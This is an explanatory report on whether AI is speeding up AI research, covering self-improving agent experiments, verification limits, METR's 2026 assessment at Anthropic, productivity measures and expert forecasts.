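Smaller improvements take more testing to confirm. Suppose an agent solves half of its tasks. Researchers would need nearly 400 independent tasks for each version to distinguish it fairly reliably from a version that solves 60 per cent. If the new version solves only 52 per cent, an improvement one-fifth as large, they would need about 9,800, or roughly 25 times as many. Running both versions on the same tasks can reduce these numbers.

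Verification could therefore slow a loop even if the system generates ideas easily. In AIDE², testing each rewrite already takes far more resources than proposing it. *Drafting Agents, Not Just Tokens* (2026) treats this as a problem of dividing a fixed budget between drafting new versions and checking them. Its method, SpecRSI, can draft several steps ahead before checking the earlier ones. It counts only confirmed gains as progress, and includes failed and unfinished work when measuring the resources used.

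*SGM* (2025) describes a statistical version of the Gödel machine, which accepts a change once there is enough evidence for it. The system has a total allowance for mistaken acceptances and sets aside part of it before each test. With more tests, each gets a smaller share on average, so a change needs stronger evidence to be accepted. Changes can't alter the evaluator or the record of how much of the allowance is left. The drawbacks include rejecting good changes when the evidence for them isn't strong enough.

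*The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) proves that, in the general case, no checker can always reach a decision while accepting every real improvement and rejecting every false one. The proof uses a proposed change whose behaviour depends on the checker's decision about it. If there are finitely many proposals and each test has a time limit, a checker can avoid this problem by trying everything. All the experiments above work under such limits, but their checkers only confirm improvement on the tests, which may differ from the improvement people want.

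Strict safety checks can stop improvement altogether. *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems* (2026) considers a checker that accepts a shrinking share of safe changes. If it accepts the first safe change with probability 1/2, the second with probability 1/4, the third with probability 1/8 and so on, it will accept only one change on average, however long the system runs. If the probabilities are 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, improvement never stops completely, but the checker accepts on average only about seven of the first thousand safe changes and about 14 of the first million.

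Better AI could reduce the resources needed for testing, for example by designing tests that reveal more about each change. Each improvement in AI could then make later improvements easier to test. Whether this is enough to accelerate research depends on whether the resources needed for testing shrink faster than the improvements do, which none of these experiments measured.

### From short runs to whole research programmes

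Most of these experiments kept the language model fixed and changed only the code around it. Ord expects this kind of loop to run out of improvements soon. The results with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 suggest that whether the loop works at all can depend on the model. When a run levels off, it may have reached the limit of what changing the code can achieve with that model, and a better model could start another period of progress.

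Rapid early improvement can also be misleading, because the loop may only be catching up with techniques that human engineers already use. The Darwin Gödel Machine started with two simple tools, and its final agent was about as good as the best open-source agent that had been independently checked. Improvements beyond that level might be much harder to find. AIDE² is better evidence that a loop can do more than catch up, since it overtook an agent that had taken two years to develop, though only by a modest amount on most tests.

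These loops are also very fast compared with most AI research. AIDE² tested a new version about every two hours, whereas training a leading model takes months. A computer can score the tasks in these loops, unlike many parts of research, such as deciding which problem to work on or judging whether a result from a small model will hold for a large one. If those parts stay slow, a much better coding agent would speed up research as a whole by less than its test scores suggest.

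For the same reasons, we can't use these experiments to estimate r for AI research. That would require a measure of efficiency for the whole programme and a record of the total effort each doubling took. The experiments provide neither, and their gains cover a small range. But they can test whether a better system makes a better improver, an assumption the historical estimates had to rely on.

An experiment would imitate AI research more closely if the system could train its own underlying model as well as rewrite the surrounding code. Zhang and colleagues considered this for the Darwin Gödel Machine but left it for later because it would need so much computation. Each round would take as long as a training run, and a fair test would need several rounds, with several repetitions of each. At the scale of the leading models, only the largest AI companies could afford it.

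## Measurements inside AI companies

Researchers at AI companies use each new model to help build the next one. This is the slow, expensive loop that the experiments above only imitate. The companies publish few of the figures that would show how well it works, but in 2026 one of them let outsiders examine its internal data.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit that tests AI systems. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, its staff worked inside Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. Their work was equivalent to about two and a half people working full-time. They interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed data on test results, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. On 5 November they published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

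According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's main conclusion was that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. METR called this estimate highly uncertain and would not be surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

Most of the published evidence comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI created the original index to compare models that took different tests. It uses a statistical model to estimate each system's capability and each test's difficulty together, and puts all the systems on one scale. Epoch AI gives Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, a score of 130, and the updated version from that October about 134. As far as Todd could work out in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Anthropic's index probably includes more coding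 and more long autonomous tasks, while Epoch's depends more on advanced mathematics.

On Anthropic's index, scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. Either Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its later growth, or its models are less closely tuned to the tests than other companies' models.

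Press accounts give different baselines for METR's estimate. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, compare the present pace with that of a year earlier. The baseline is actually the 19 months from March 2024 to October 2025, as both Bot Mutiny and EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) report. AI progress was already speeding up during those months. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of capability, and attributed it to models that reason through a problem before answering. METR's estimate is therefore of a further speed-up, relative to a baseline that already included some of this acceleration.

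A faster trend can also be hard to distinguish from a single jump. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) accepts that the scores of Anthropic's public models alone could show no change of pace apart from one jump when the company introduced its larger Mythos models. He thinks the unreleased models in METR's data rule this out. In *dprkay's Shortform*, the LessWrong commenter dprkay (2026) redrew the chart and found that a jump followed by growth at about 1.6 times the old pace also fits well, which would still be an acceleration, but a smaller one.

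METR guessed that AI caused about 80 per cent of the current acceleration. It was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training was not the cause, though it thought factors other than AI had probably contributed in late 2025. EconoTimes adds that METR had no decisive evidence about AI's share and that Anthropic's staff disagreed about it. According to dprkay, at least two of the researchers METR quotes named hiring as one of the biggest factors.

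Readers can't check much of this, because Anthropic had the right to redact anything that was not public. METR writes that the company redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative", and that Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other AI developers speed up. The redacted material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks, which an outsider would need to estimate the returns to research effort. METR took no payment from Anthropic and deserves some trust as an independent observer, but the published chart alone supports the faster pace much better than it supports the 80 per cent figure.

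### What Anthropic and Google DeepMind report

Anthropic's reported code output per engineer has risen much faster than its models' scores. *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. In a securities filing that October, Anthropic stated that Claude had written over 90 per cent of the company's code contributions in September, and that daily code contributed per engineer in the third quarter was over 45 times the 2024 level.

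Code is only part of research, so Anthropic has also tried to measure how much of the work AI leads. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies report how much of their AI research AI performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how they divide their computing power. Anthropic estimates that Claude, under human supervision, led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1 per cent in February. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, and AI could lead more of the work without making it faster. But if the trend is roughly right, AI's role changed a great deal in six months.

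Anthropic also compared Claude's judgement with that of human researchers in making AI research decisions. Cunningham and colleagues report that Claude models released in 2025 did better than the researchers 50 per cent of the time, and that Mythos Preview did better 64 per cent of the time in April 2026. This change is smaller than the growth in code, but it may matter more, because AI can write almost unlimited code to test bad ideas.

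According to the news site Decrypt, Google DeepMind, by contrast, said in October 2026 that it had found no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. Its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88 per cent of code changes. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, had scored above the trend, which the company credited to more computing power and investment.

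In an interview published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of Google DeepMind's leaders, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the company's recent gains. This and the October statement could both be true. AI might have begun to make a large difference only with the latest models, or it might contribute a lot to each gain while the gains continue at the old rate. The October statement is better evidence about pace because it refers to a measured trend, while "a major factor" could describe almost any useful tool. The two companies, or their indices, may also differ.

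### Why code and opinions are poor measures

In July, METR (2026) estimated how much the eightfold increase in code per engineer might raise research productivity. If researchers used to spend half their time coding, and coding and other work can partly replace each other, eight times as much code makes a researcher about 8^0.5, or 2.8, times as productive. Other standard models also gave more than a doubling. These estimates assume that the new code is as concise and useful as the old. Anthropic itself thinks the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

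Applying the same formula to the 45-fold figure gives a 6.7-fold gain. The two figures may measure slightly different things, but it is hard to believe that Anthropic's researchers became more than twice as productive from one quarter to the next. More likely, producing code became so easy that people started doing it for less valuable purposes.

People can misjudge how much AI speeds them up. In a trial that METR ran in early 2025, experienced software developers took about 20 per cent longer on tasks when they could use AI, but they believed that AI had made them faster. METR tried to repeat the trial with newer tools but could not trust the results (METR 2026). Many developers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI, and those who did take part sometimes ran several AI agents at once, which made it difficult to record how long a task took. METR thinks that developers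 had become faster by early 2026, but it had only very weak evidence of how much.

Surveys cost less than trials but are less reliable. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, technical workers typically put their gains at 1.4-fold to twofold, but METR warned that people struggle to answer complicated quantitative questions. METR (2026) also found that a staff survey Anthropic used in a report on the risks of its models provided little evidence, because of its small sample, its framing and its coarse answers, and that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no".

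A better method is to give people the same task and randomly assign each person an AI system. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot that did this. Participants had eight hours to speed up a program that fine-tunes a model, using either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as the others did in eight, so they were about 1.8 times as fast. This method avoids the need to find people willing to work without AI, and it measures how much an improvement in AI speeds up research, which is what matters for a feedback loop. But the pilot covered only one task, with a result that a computer can check, and participants did not have to decide what was worth working on.

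### Few signs of acceleration in public records

If AI makes researchers much more productive, we would expect more discoveries. In August 2026, METR looked for such an increase in the public record. Human Progress' *Public cyber vulnerability discoveries have accelerated sharply* quotes METR's three main findings: the discovery of software vulnerabilities had sped up sharply, mathematics had sped up somewhat, and improvements to algorithms had shown no dramatic acceleration.

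The last finding, which is the most relevant to AI research, relies partly on two long-running public contests. In nanoGPT, people try to train a small language model to a fixed standard as quickly as possible, and in CIFAR-10 they do the same with an image classifier. AI systems helped set some records in both, but the rate of improvement has not clearly changed in either. METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) calls this somewhat puzzling, because another group had used AI at very little cost to set new records on all five optimisation problems it tried.

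One possible explanation is that each record has to beat the last, so every success makes the next one harder, whereas a search for vulnerabilities can move on to another program. There is also less reason to publish an algorithm than a mathematical proof. METR notes that AI companies may be making discoveries they don't disclose, and a company that found a much cheaper way to train a model would have good reason to keep it secret. The contests are therefore decent evidence that AI had not transformed algorithm research in general by August, but weak evidence about what was happening inside the leading companies.

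### How a large gain can stay hidden

In September 2026, the technology writer Ramez Naam was sceptical about how much AI was speeding up AI research. Staff at Anthropic had reported a fourfold gain in productivity that spring, but nobody saw AI improve four times as fast. Companies were also spending far more on researchers and computing power, so progress should have sped up even if AI had contributed nothing.

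The best reply is that a large gain in research labour can produce a much smaller gain in progress. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works backwards from METR's estimate to show how large the difference could be. (She works at METR, but she did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence.) Her argument has three steps:

1. Capability depends on training computing power as well as algorithms. If computing power grows at its old rate, algorithms have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast for capability to improve twice as fast.
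2. Finding better algorithms takes experiments as well as labour. If the two matter equally, and computing power for experiments also grows at its old rate, labour has to rise by the square of that speed-up, or roughly four- to ninefold.
3. Faster progress uses up the easier ideas sooner. After several months at the new pace, the necessary gain in labour might be about tenfold.

Each step depends on a simple model, and Cotra warns that the true figure could be much higher or lower. She notes that the tenfold figure is close to the twelvefold gain Anthropic staff reported in informal polls. But METR gave those polls little weight because respondents had not thought much about their answers, so the agreement may be a coincidence.

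The third step is the least obvious. Suppose that research effort and algorithmic efficiency both triple every year, with λ and β equal to 1. AI then makes research four times as productive overnight, but improves no further. Efficiency at first grows four times as fast as before, but after six months it grows only about 1.8 times as fast, and after a year only a third faster. Someone who measured growth only at the end of that year might conclude that AI had done very little.

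The same example also counts against the view that AI gave research a single boost. If Anthropic has kept up double its old pace for a year, something must have kept adding to its research effort. Continued improvements in AI could explain this, but so could rising spending.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, attributes a large part of the acceleration to spending on computing power. In his model, software progress is proportional to labour to the power 0.55 times research computing power to the power 0.45. With computing power on its old trend, labour would have to rise about 3.5-fold to double the pace of progress. If computing power is twice what the old trend would have given, labour only has to double. A company whose researchers have more ideas has good reason to buy more chips to test them, and once Tadepalli allows for this, AI's share of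 the acceleration falls below half.

His argument is consistent with METR's confidence that computing power for training was not the cause, because he is writing about the chips that run experiments. Chips that Anthropic buys because its researchers have become more productive are an effect of AI, but also an outside input. A loop that needs them would slow down if the supply of chips or money stopped growing.

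### A threshold of 15 per cent per point

Cunningham and colleagues have tried to turn figures like these into a test of whether the loop can sustain itself. They use the condition from the economic models above, that the elasticities around the loop must multiply to more than 1. The calculation has three parts:

- Returns to research effort (r) are about 1, because training efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year.
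- One per cent more efficiency adds about 0.065 points to a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index. This gives an elasticity of 6.5, because Cunningham and colleagues define capability as the exponential of the index. At this rate, doubling efficiency adds 4.5 points.
- The last part is how much each point on the index raises research productivity, for which they had almost no direct evidence.

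They therefore calculated how large the missing number would have to be. One point on the index takes about 15 per cent more efficiency (1 divided by 6.5). With an r of 1, each further 15 per cent gain in efficiency takes 15 per cent more research effort. So if each point makes research at least 15 per cent more productive, every improvement provides the extra research effort needed for the next one. For example, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have had to make Anthropic's research 15 per cent more productive.

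To estimate the actual figure, Cunningham and colleagues compared Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025 and scores 16 points less. They assumed that AI gave engineers no clear benefit at the earlier date and a fourfold gain by the later one, as Anthropic's staff reported. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent per point, well below the threshold. Reaching 15 per cent per point would have taken about a twelvefold gain. (These percentages compound continuously, so they add up to a little more than they seem to.)

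Each part of the calculation could be wrong, and the result is very sensitive to r. Research would have to become about 140 times as productive over the 16 points if r were 0.5, but only 3.4 times as productive if r were 2. The reported fourfold gain would pass the test with any r above about 1.8, and the estimate from publications on language models was 1.9. Cunningham and colleagues cite one recent estimate that efficiency improves tenfold a year rather than threefold, which would push r above 2. But OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power going to AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. If research effort is growing that much faster than staff numbers, r is lower.

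The figure of 6.5 comes from comparing models trained with different amounts of computing power. It applies to better algorithms only if they have the same effect as more of it, which is doubtful if many algorithms save more computing power in large models than in small ones. The index is also imprecise. Epoch AI's range for the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet is about 130 to 139, so a one-point difference between two models means little.

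The fourfold gain is probably too high, as Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge. People's reports of faster work on their own tasks also leave out experiments, which a better model doesn't necessarily speed up. Another way of estimating the missing number gives a much lower answer. By one estimate, improving an AI researcher by one point on the index is equivalent to running 15 to 30 per cent more copies of the old one. The effect on research as a whole is that percentage multiplied by the share of research spending that goes on running AI researchers. Even at the upper end of the estimate, a company would have to spend half its research budget on running them to reach 15 per cent per point. No company has published its share.

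The most serious weakness may be that 9 per cent is an average over more than a year. As an invented example, suppose the first eight points made research 20 per cent more productive and the next eight raised productivity to four times its starting level. Those last eight points would then have added about 15 per cent each, almost exactly the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the return has been rising, and they don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

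### Whether the November evidence changes the answer

The calibration came out two months before METR's assessment, so METR's doubled pace is a useful check on it. In the model, a loop below the threshold still raises the pace of progress. If each gain in capability produces a further gain half as large, the total is 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + ..., or twice the original gain. So if staff and computing power keep growing as before, progress settles at double its old pace. The table shows the result for fractions other than half, using the same r of 1 and elasticity of 6.5.

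| Gain in research productivity per index point | Share of each gain that comes back | Pace, compared with no feedback |
|---|---|---|
| 3.6% | 0.23 | 1.3 times |
| 7.7% | 0.50 | 2 times |
| 8.7% (a fourfold gain over 16 points) | 0.56 | 2.3 times |
| 10.3% | 0.67 | 3 times |
| 13.8% | 0.90 | 10 times |
| 15.4% or more | 1 or more | keeps rising |

METR's central estimate corresponds to 7.7 per cent per point, and its range of 1.3 to 3 times the old pace corresponds to 3.6 to 10.3 per cent. If AI caused only 80 per cent of the acceleration, the central figure falls to about 6.8 per cent. So the November evidence fits the September calibration surprisingly well. It makes a strong feedback loop much more credible than staff surveys did, but it suggests a loop below the threshold.

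This holds only if the pace has settled. A loop that had passed the threshold a few months earlier could also be running at twice the old pace now and still be accelerating towards three or four times. The staff polls provide a rough check. Reported gains rose from fourfold in the spring to as much as twelvefold in October, while Anthropic's index was rising by about 29 points a year. At that rate, a threefold increase in half a year is about 8 per cent per point, which is no higher than the earlier average. But the polls are poor evidence, and a point on Anthropic's index may not equal a point on Epoch's.

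METR's pilot provides another check, but only for a single task. A 1.8-fold speed-up would reach the threshold only if Fable 5 were less than about four points ahead of Opus 4.6. Since the pilot measured only human working time, the speed-up for research as a whole would be smaller.

Even below the threshold, raising the share of each gain that feeds back into further progress from 0.5 to 0.9 would increase the pace of progress from twice its old level to ten times. The pace could therefore keep rising for years as AI becomes more useful in research, even if the loop could never sustain the acceleration on its own.

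### What would tell the possibilities apart

Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". As Cotra describes it, the threshold is reached when capabilities improve at twice the fastest sustained pace from before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. She thinks Anthropic has already crossed it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) more cautiously finds it plausible that the company's July models had crossed its early-warning threshold. A doubled pace is worth watching for, but a one-off speed-up would meet the threshold just as a self-reinforcing acceleration would.

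The pace of research should change differently over time in each case. If AI gave research a single boost, the pace would drift back towards its old level within a year or two. With a feedback loop of constant strength below the threshold, the pace would settle at a higher level, but it would fall if companies stopped adding staff and chips. Above the threshold, it would keep rising even if they stopped. Leading companies are unlikely to stop buying chips for an experiment, so researchers need to measure the inputs and subtract their effect.

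Cunningham and colleagues list figures that companies could publish, including the computing power used for each model since 2024, from which outsiders could estimate efficiency, and research spending broken down into staff, experiments and running AI researchers. Companies could also ask their research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the computing power, and with twice both. This would be an easy way to estimate how much a shortage of chips would slow research.

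Measuring the number missing from the calibration requires a different kind of study. METR's pilot compared two models once. A company could repeat the comparison with every new model, using a wider range of research tasks and a fixed budget for experiments, and plot the productivity gain per index point from one model to the next. Gains of 7, 7 and 7 per cent would suggest a faster but steady pace, while gains of 7, 10 and 14 per cent would suggest that the threshold was close. Each comparison would need many more participants than the pilot, because the difference between 14 and 16 per cent is small compared with the differences between researchers.

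## What researchers and forecasters expect

People who work at AI companies have seen evidence that outsiders haven't, including the material Anthropic redacted from METR's assessment, so their opinions could be informative in ways that published measurements can't. But most surveys and forecasts are about when AI will be able to do AI research, or whether progress will get faster, and hardly any are about whether it would keep getting faster.

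### Interviews with 25 researchers

*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports on interviews with 25 AI researchers in August and September 2025. Seven worked at leading AI companies, four had left such companies, nine were academics, and the other five worked elsewhere in industry or at nonprofits. The interviewers had invited 182 people, whom they found through papers, conference workshops and personal recommendations.

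The researchers largely agreed on how automation would begin. Seventeen expected AI systems to become very good at programming first and then move on to AI research. Only two clearly rejected the idea that AI could recursively improve itself, and 20 ranked the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks from AI. They disagreed much more about what would happen once AI systems could do research on their own. Sixteen of the interviews included technical doubts about explosive growth.

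The most common doubt, raised in 11 interviews, was about computing power. Five people mentioned a shortage of data. Fifteen interviewees distinguished between carrying out research and deciding what to research, and often expected the second to be harder for AI. Two of them thought AI could easily produce ideas but would struggle to tell the good ones from the bad. A PhD student said that a few ideas matter far more than the rest, that even experts with decades of experience find them hard to recognise, and that AI models tend to learn what is typical rather than exceptional.

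These obstacles also appear in the economic models, as the shortage of experiments and the tasks that only people can do. The interviews add some information about which ones worry researchers. The worry about judgement may already be less serious, since Anthropic's comparison of research decisions favoured Claude more often in April 2026 than in 2025.

Researchers at leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automation through steady improvement of existing methods, while academics more often expected major obstacles. Company researchers said they had seen one objection after another turn out to be false. Academics described a sceptical culture in which someone who brings up an intelligence explosion risks being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". Both groups have reasons to be biased. People who believe in rapid progress are more likely to join AI companies, and those companies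 need to impress investors.

First-hand experience of fast progress is good evidence that AI will be able to do more of the research. It is weaker evidence about whether that research will speed up further progress, because the companies were also buying far more computing power during those years.

Field and colleagues did not choose people at random or ask for probabilities, so the interviews can't show what share of researchers expect self-sustaining acceleration. The definition they gave participants would have made this difficult anyway, because two people could both expect an intelligence explosion and have quite different growth curves in mind. Field and colleagues described each generation of AI as building the next "faster and better than the last time", but also described the result as exponential growth, which has a constant doubling time. They defined the process as self-sustaining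 if it no longer needed human intervention, and did not mention whether the supply of chips was growing.

### A more direct question from 2023

In 2023, AI Impacts, a project that surveys AI researchers, asked some of them about an argument for the feedback loop. According to the argument, if AI systems do nearly all research and development, their improvements will speed up technological progress, including progress in AI. This loop could make technological progress more than ten times as fast in less than five years.

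Of the 299 people who answered, 29 per cent thought the argument was likely or quite likely to be broadly correct, 24 per cent gave it about an even chance, and 47 per cent thought it unlikely or quite unlikely. If each answer is counted as the middle of its probability range, the average probability is about 44 per cent.

This question is unusually useful because it specifies feedback as the cause and assumes that automation has already happened. But even a confident yes doesn't imply self-sustaining acceleration, because progress could become ten times as fast and then stay at that pace. The question also covers technology in general, so someone who expects AI software to improve explosively might still answer no because medical trials and factories would slow progress elsewhere.

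### A threefold acceleration before 2029

METR (2025) worked with the Forecasting Research Institute on a pilot survey of eight experts on AI or AI forecasting and ten superforecasters, who have excellent records of predicting world events but don't specialise in AI. The median expert gave a 20 per cent chance of a threefold acceleration before 2029, and the median superforecaster gave 8 per cent.

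The survey measured progress by effective compute, which combines computing power with better algorithms. Its growth between two models is the factor by which the older model's computing power would have to increase, with the same algorithms, to match the newer model. For example, if the newer model used twice the computing power and its algorithms needed half as much for the same performance, effective compute grew fourfold.

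The forecasters had to estimate the chance that, in some two-year period before 2029, effective compute would grow by at least as large a factor as it did in the six years from 2018 through 2023. If it had grown tenfold a year during those six years (an invented figure), it would have grown a millionfold in total. Matching that in two years would require growth of a thousandfold a year.

Those two years have to begin by the end of 2026 to finish in time. An explosion that started in 2028 would count only if it were large enough to make up for slower growth in 2027. The forecast can also come true without feedback, because effective compute includes the chips that companies buy. But both groups thought growth in physical computing power was unlikely to speed up much, and that improvements made after a model's main training were the most likely to accelerate.

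METR also asked how the odds would change if AI systems outperformed human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month. The experts' median barely moved, to 20.5 per cent, but the superforecasters' rose to 18 per cent. Much of the original gap therefore seems to have come from disagreement about how capable AI would become.

The experts in the survey thought a threefold acceleration was more likely than not if a panel of experts agreed that AI could replace human researchers, but some superforecasters were much more sceptical. This remaining disagreement about the effects of automation is closer to a disagreement about returns to research.

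The groups were so small that one or two people could noticeably shift the medians, and METR saw signs that some participants had understood the terms differently. The forecasts date from August 2025. METR later found that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before. This makes a threefold acceleration more plausible than it seemed then, although the finding used a different measure and covered only one company.

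### When AI could build its own successor

In May 2026, Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, estimated a chance of 60 per cent or more that by the end of 2028 an AI system will be able to build its own successor without any human involvement (Clark 2026, *Import AI 455*). He gives a 30 per cent chance for 2027.

This forecast is about automation, and it could come true even if each new model took longer to build than the last or brought a smaller improvement. In the economic models' terms, AI could be doing all the research while r was still below 1.

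Clark's reasoning is also mostly about automation. He thinks AI systems can't yet come up with radically new ideas, but that most AI research doesn't need them. Researchers usually make a working system larger, see what breaks and fix it. He expects that even fairly uncreative AI systems could advance themselves this way, though more slowly than systems with original insights.

One of his examples is a test in which Claude models try to speed up a program that trains a small language model. They made it 2.9 times as fast in May 2025, 16.5 times in November, 30 times in February 2026 and 52 times in April. A human researcher would need four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. The speedup grew by about 34 per cent a month over the first interval, 22 per cent over the second and 32 per cent over the third. The models improved very rapidly at a task that matters for AI research, but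 the growth rate did not clearly rise.

In an interview for Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Clark said that "if anything, the speed will accelerate further", but he gave no odds for this. To turn his forecast into one of acceleration, we would need a second probability, such as the roughly 60 per cent that Davidson and Houlden give for acceleration after full automation. Multiplying that by the probability in Clark's forecast gives 36 per cent. The definitions don't match well enough for this to be a serious estimate, but it shows how much the second step can lower the probability.

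In *My AI Opinions*, Scott Alexander, a blogger who writes about AI, forecasts how long it will take to get from AI that can do 90 per cent of knowledge jobs to AI that is obviously smarter than the top human geniuses in 90 per cent of fields. He gives a 25 per cent chance that this will take less than a year, 50 per cent that it will take less than four years, and 75 per cent that it will take less than ten. Even a short gap wouldn't prove that progress was accelerating, because the two levels of ability might be close together.

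### How accurate past forecasts were

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compares forecasts with 18 months of results. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less, while company leaders slightly overestimated it.

The Forecasting Research Institute's regular panel of experts and superforecasters had similar trouble. The table combines some of Todd's examples with results from the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* and *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*.

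| Question | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on the FrontierMath test at the end of 2026 | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on a set of hard programming problems at the end of 2026 | 14% (median expert) | 33% soon after the survey closed |
| Length of software task that AI completes with 80% success at the end of 2026 | 3.4 hours (median expert) | 3.1 hours by 8 May 2026 |
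| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic at the end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July, by Todd's count |
| When AI will solve a famous open problem in mathematics | about 2054 (median of over 1,000 researchers) | apparently September 2026, according to Todd, though full validation could take years |

These large errors are a good reason to distrust anyone who dismisses rapid progress because most experts don't expect it. But none of the questions was about returns to research. Scores and revenue can rise faster than expected because companies spend more, or because AI gives research a one-off boost. So the forecasters could have greatly underestimated the results on every question and still be right that r is below 1.

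Whether the same bias affects forecasts of acceleration depends on its cause. Todd says he erred partly because he misunderstood test scores, on which a rise from 2 to 4 per cent can represent as much progress as a rise from 10 to 20 per cent. That mistake has little to do with feedback. But he also expected the faster progress that began in 2024 to slow again, and gave too little weight to the chance that it would speed up further. Forecasters who make this second mistake would probably also underestimate a threefold acceleration.

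Some forecasts about AI research have instead overestimated progress. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that two of the group's forecasters, Daniel Kokotajlo and Thomas Larsen, overestimated 2025 progress on RE-Bench, a test of day-long AI research tasks. Moving every forecast towards faster progress would therefore be a mistake.

### Opinions that share the same evidence

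In September 2026, Chan and colleagues wrote that preliminary evidence suggested feedback could overcome diminishing returns and compress years of AI progress into months. Twenty-two researchers are behind the paper, including Clark and the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, according to the Korean news report *AI가 AI 개발하는 시대⋯석학들 "지능 폭발, 인류 위협"* (정, 2026). Their support makes the argument harder to dismiss, but the paper's projection uses the estimates of lambda and beta from past research, so it shouldn't count as a second, independent estimate of r. Clark's support for the paper isn't independent of his own forecast either.

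Forecasts can also repeat a model's assumptions. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) changed its median date for the full automation of coding by about three to five years, mainly because of improvements to its model of how AI speeds up AI research, and less because of new evidence.

In November 2026, several forecasters shortened their timelines after METR published its assessment of Anthropic. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes new forecasts from the AI Futures Project, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. Christiano expects very rapid progress very soon, and Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030. Mowshowitz himself puts the chance that an AI system will be able to fully automate AI research in 2027 at somewhat under half. He thinks many of the changes came late, because the companies had already described how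 fast they were moving. The new forecasts may be better than the old ones, but they don't independently confirm METR's finding, because the forecasters relied partly on that finding to make them.

*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement signed by 1,171 employees of leading AI companies, says that those companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, but that it is "hard to predict exactly how much this will accelerate AI progress". The signatories also see a real risk that capabilities will rapidly accelerate beyond people's ability to understand or control them. Many of them have access to internal data, so their uncertainty is informative. If the data clearly showed r to be far above or far below 1, we might expect a more definite statement, although one with so many signatures has to be acceptable to people with different views.

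Expert judgement is most useful for questions with little public data, such as how much a chip shortage would slow a company's research, or how well AI chooses between ideas. The Forecasting Research Institute designed its late-2025 survey around AI that improves AI, but the results it highlighted were about a programming test, hiring, company values and data centres. A survey could address acceleration more directly by asking people how long the first, third and fifth doublings of algorithmic efficiency would take if AI did all the research at a leading company and the company stopped adding chips. Shorter times for later doublings would mean that they expect acceleration without outside inputs, at least over that range.

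AI systems could also answer such questions. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) notes that they now match the best human forecasters on ordinary questions, but nobody yet knows how well this skill carries over to conditional ones. A question about research after full automation is conditional and has no close precedent, so a good record on elections or company revenue would be only weak evidence that a person or an AI system could answer it well.
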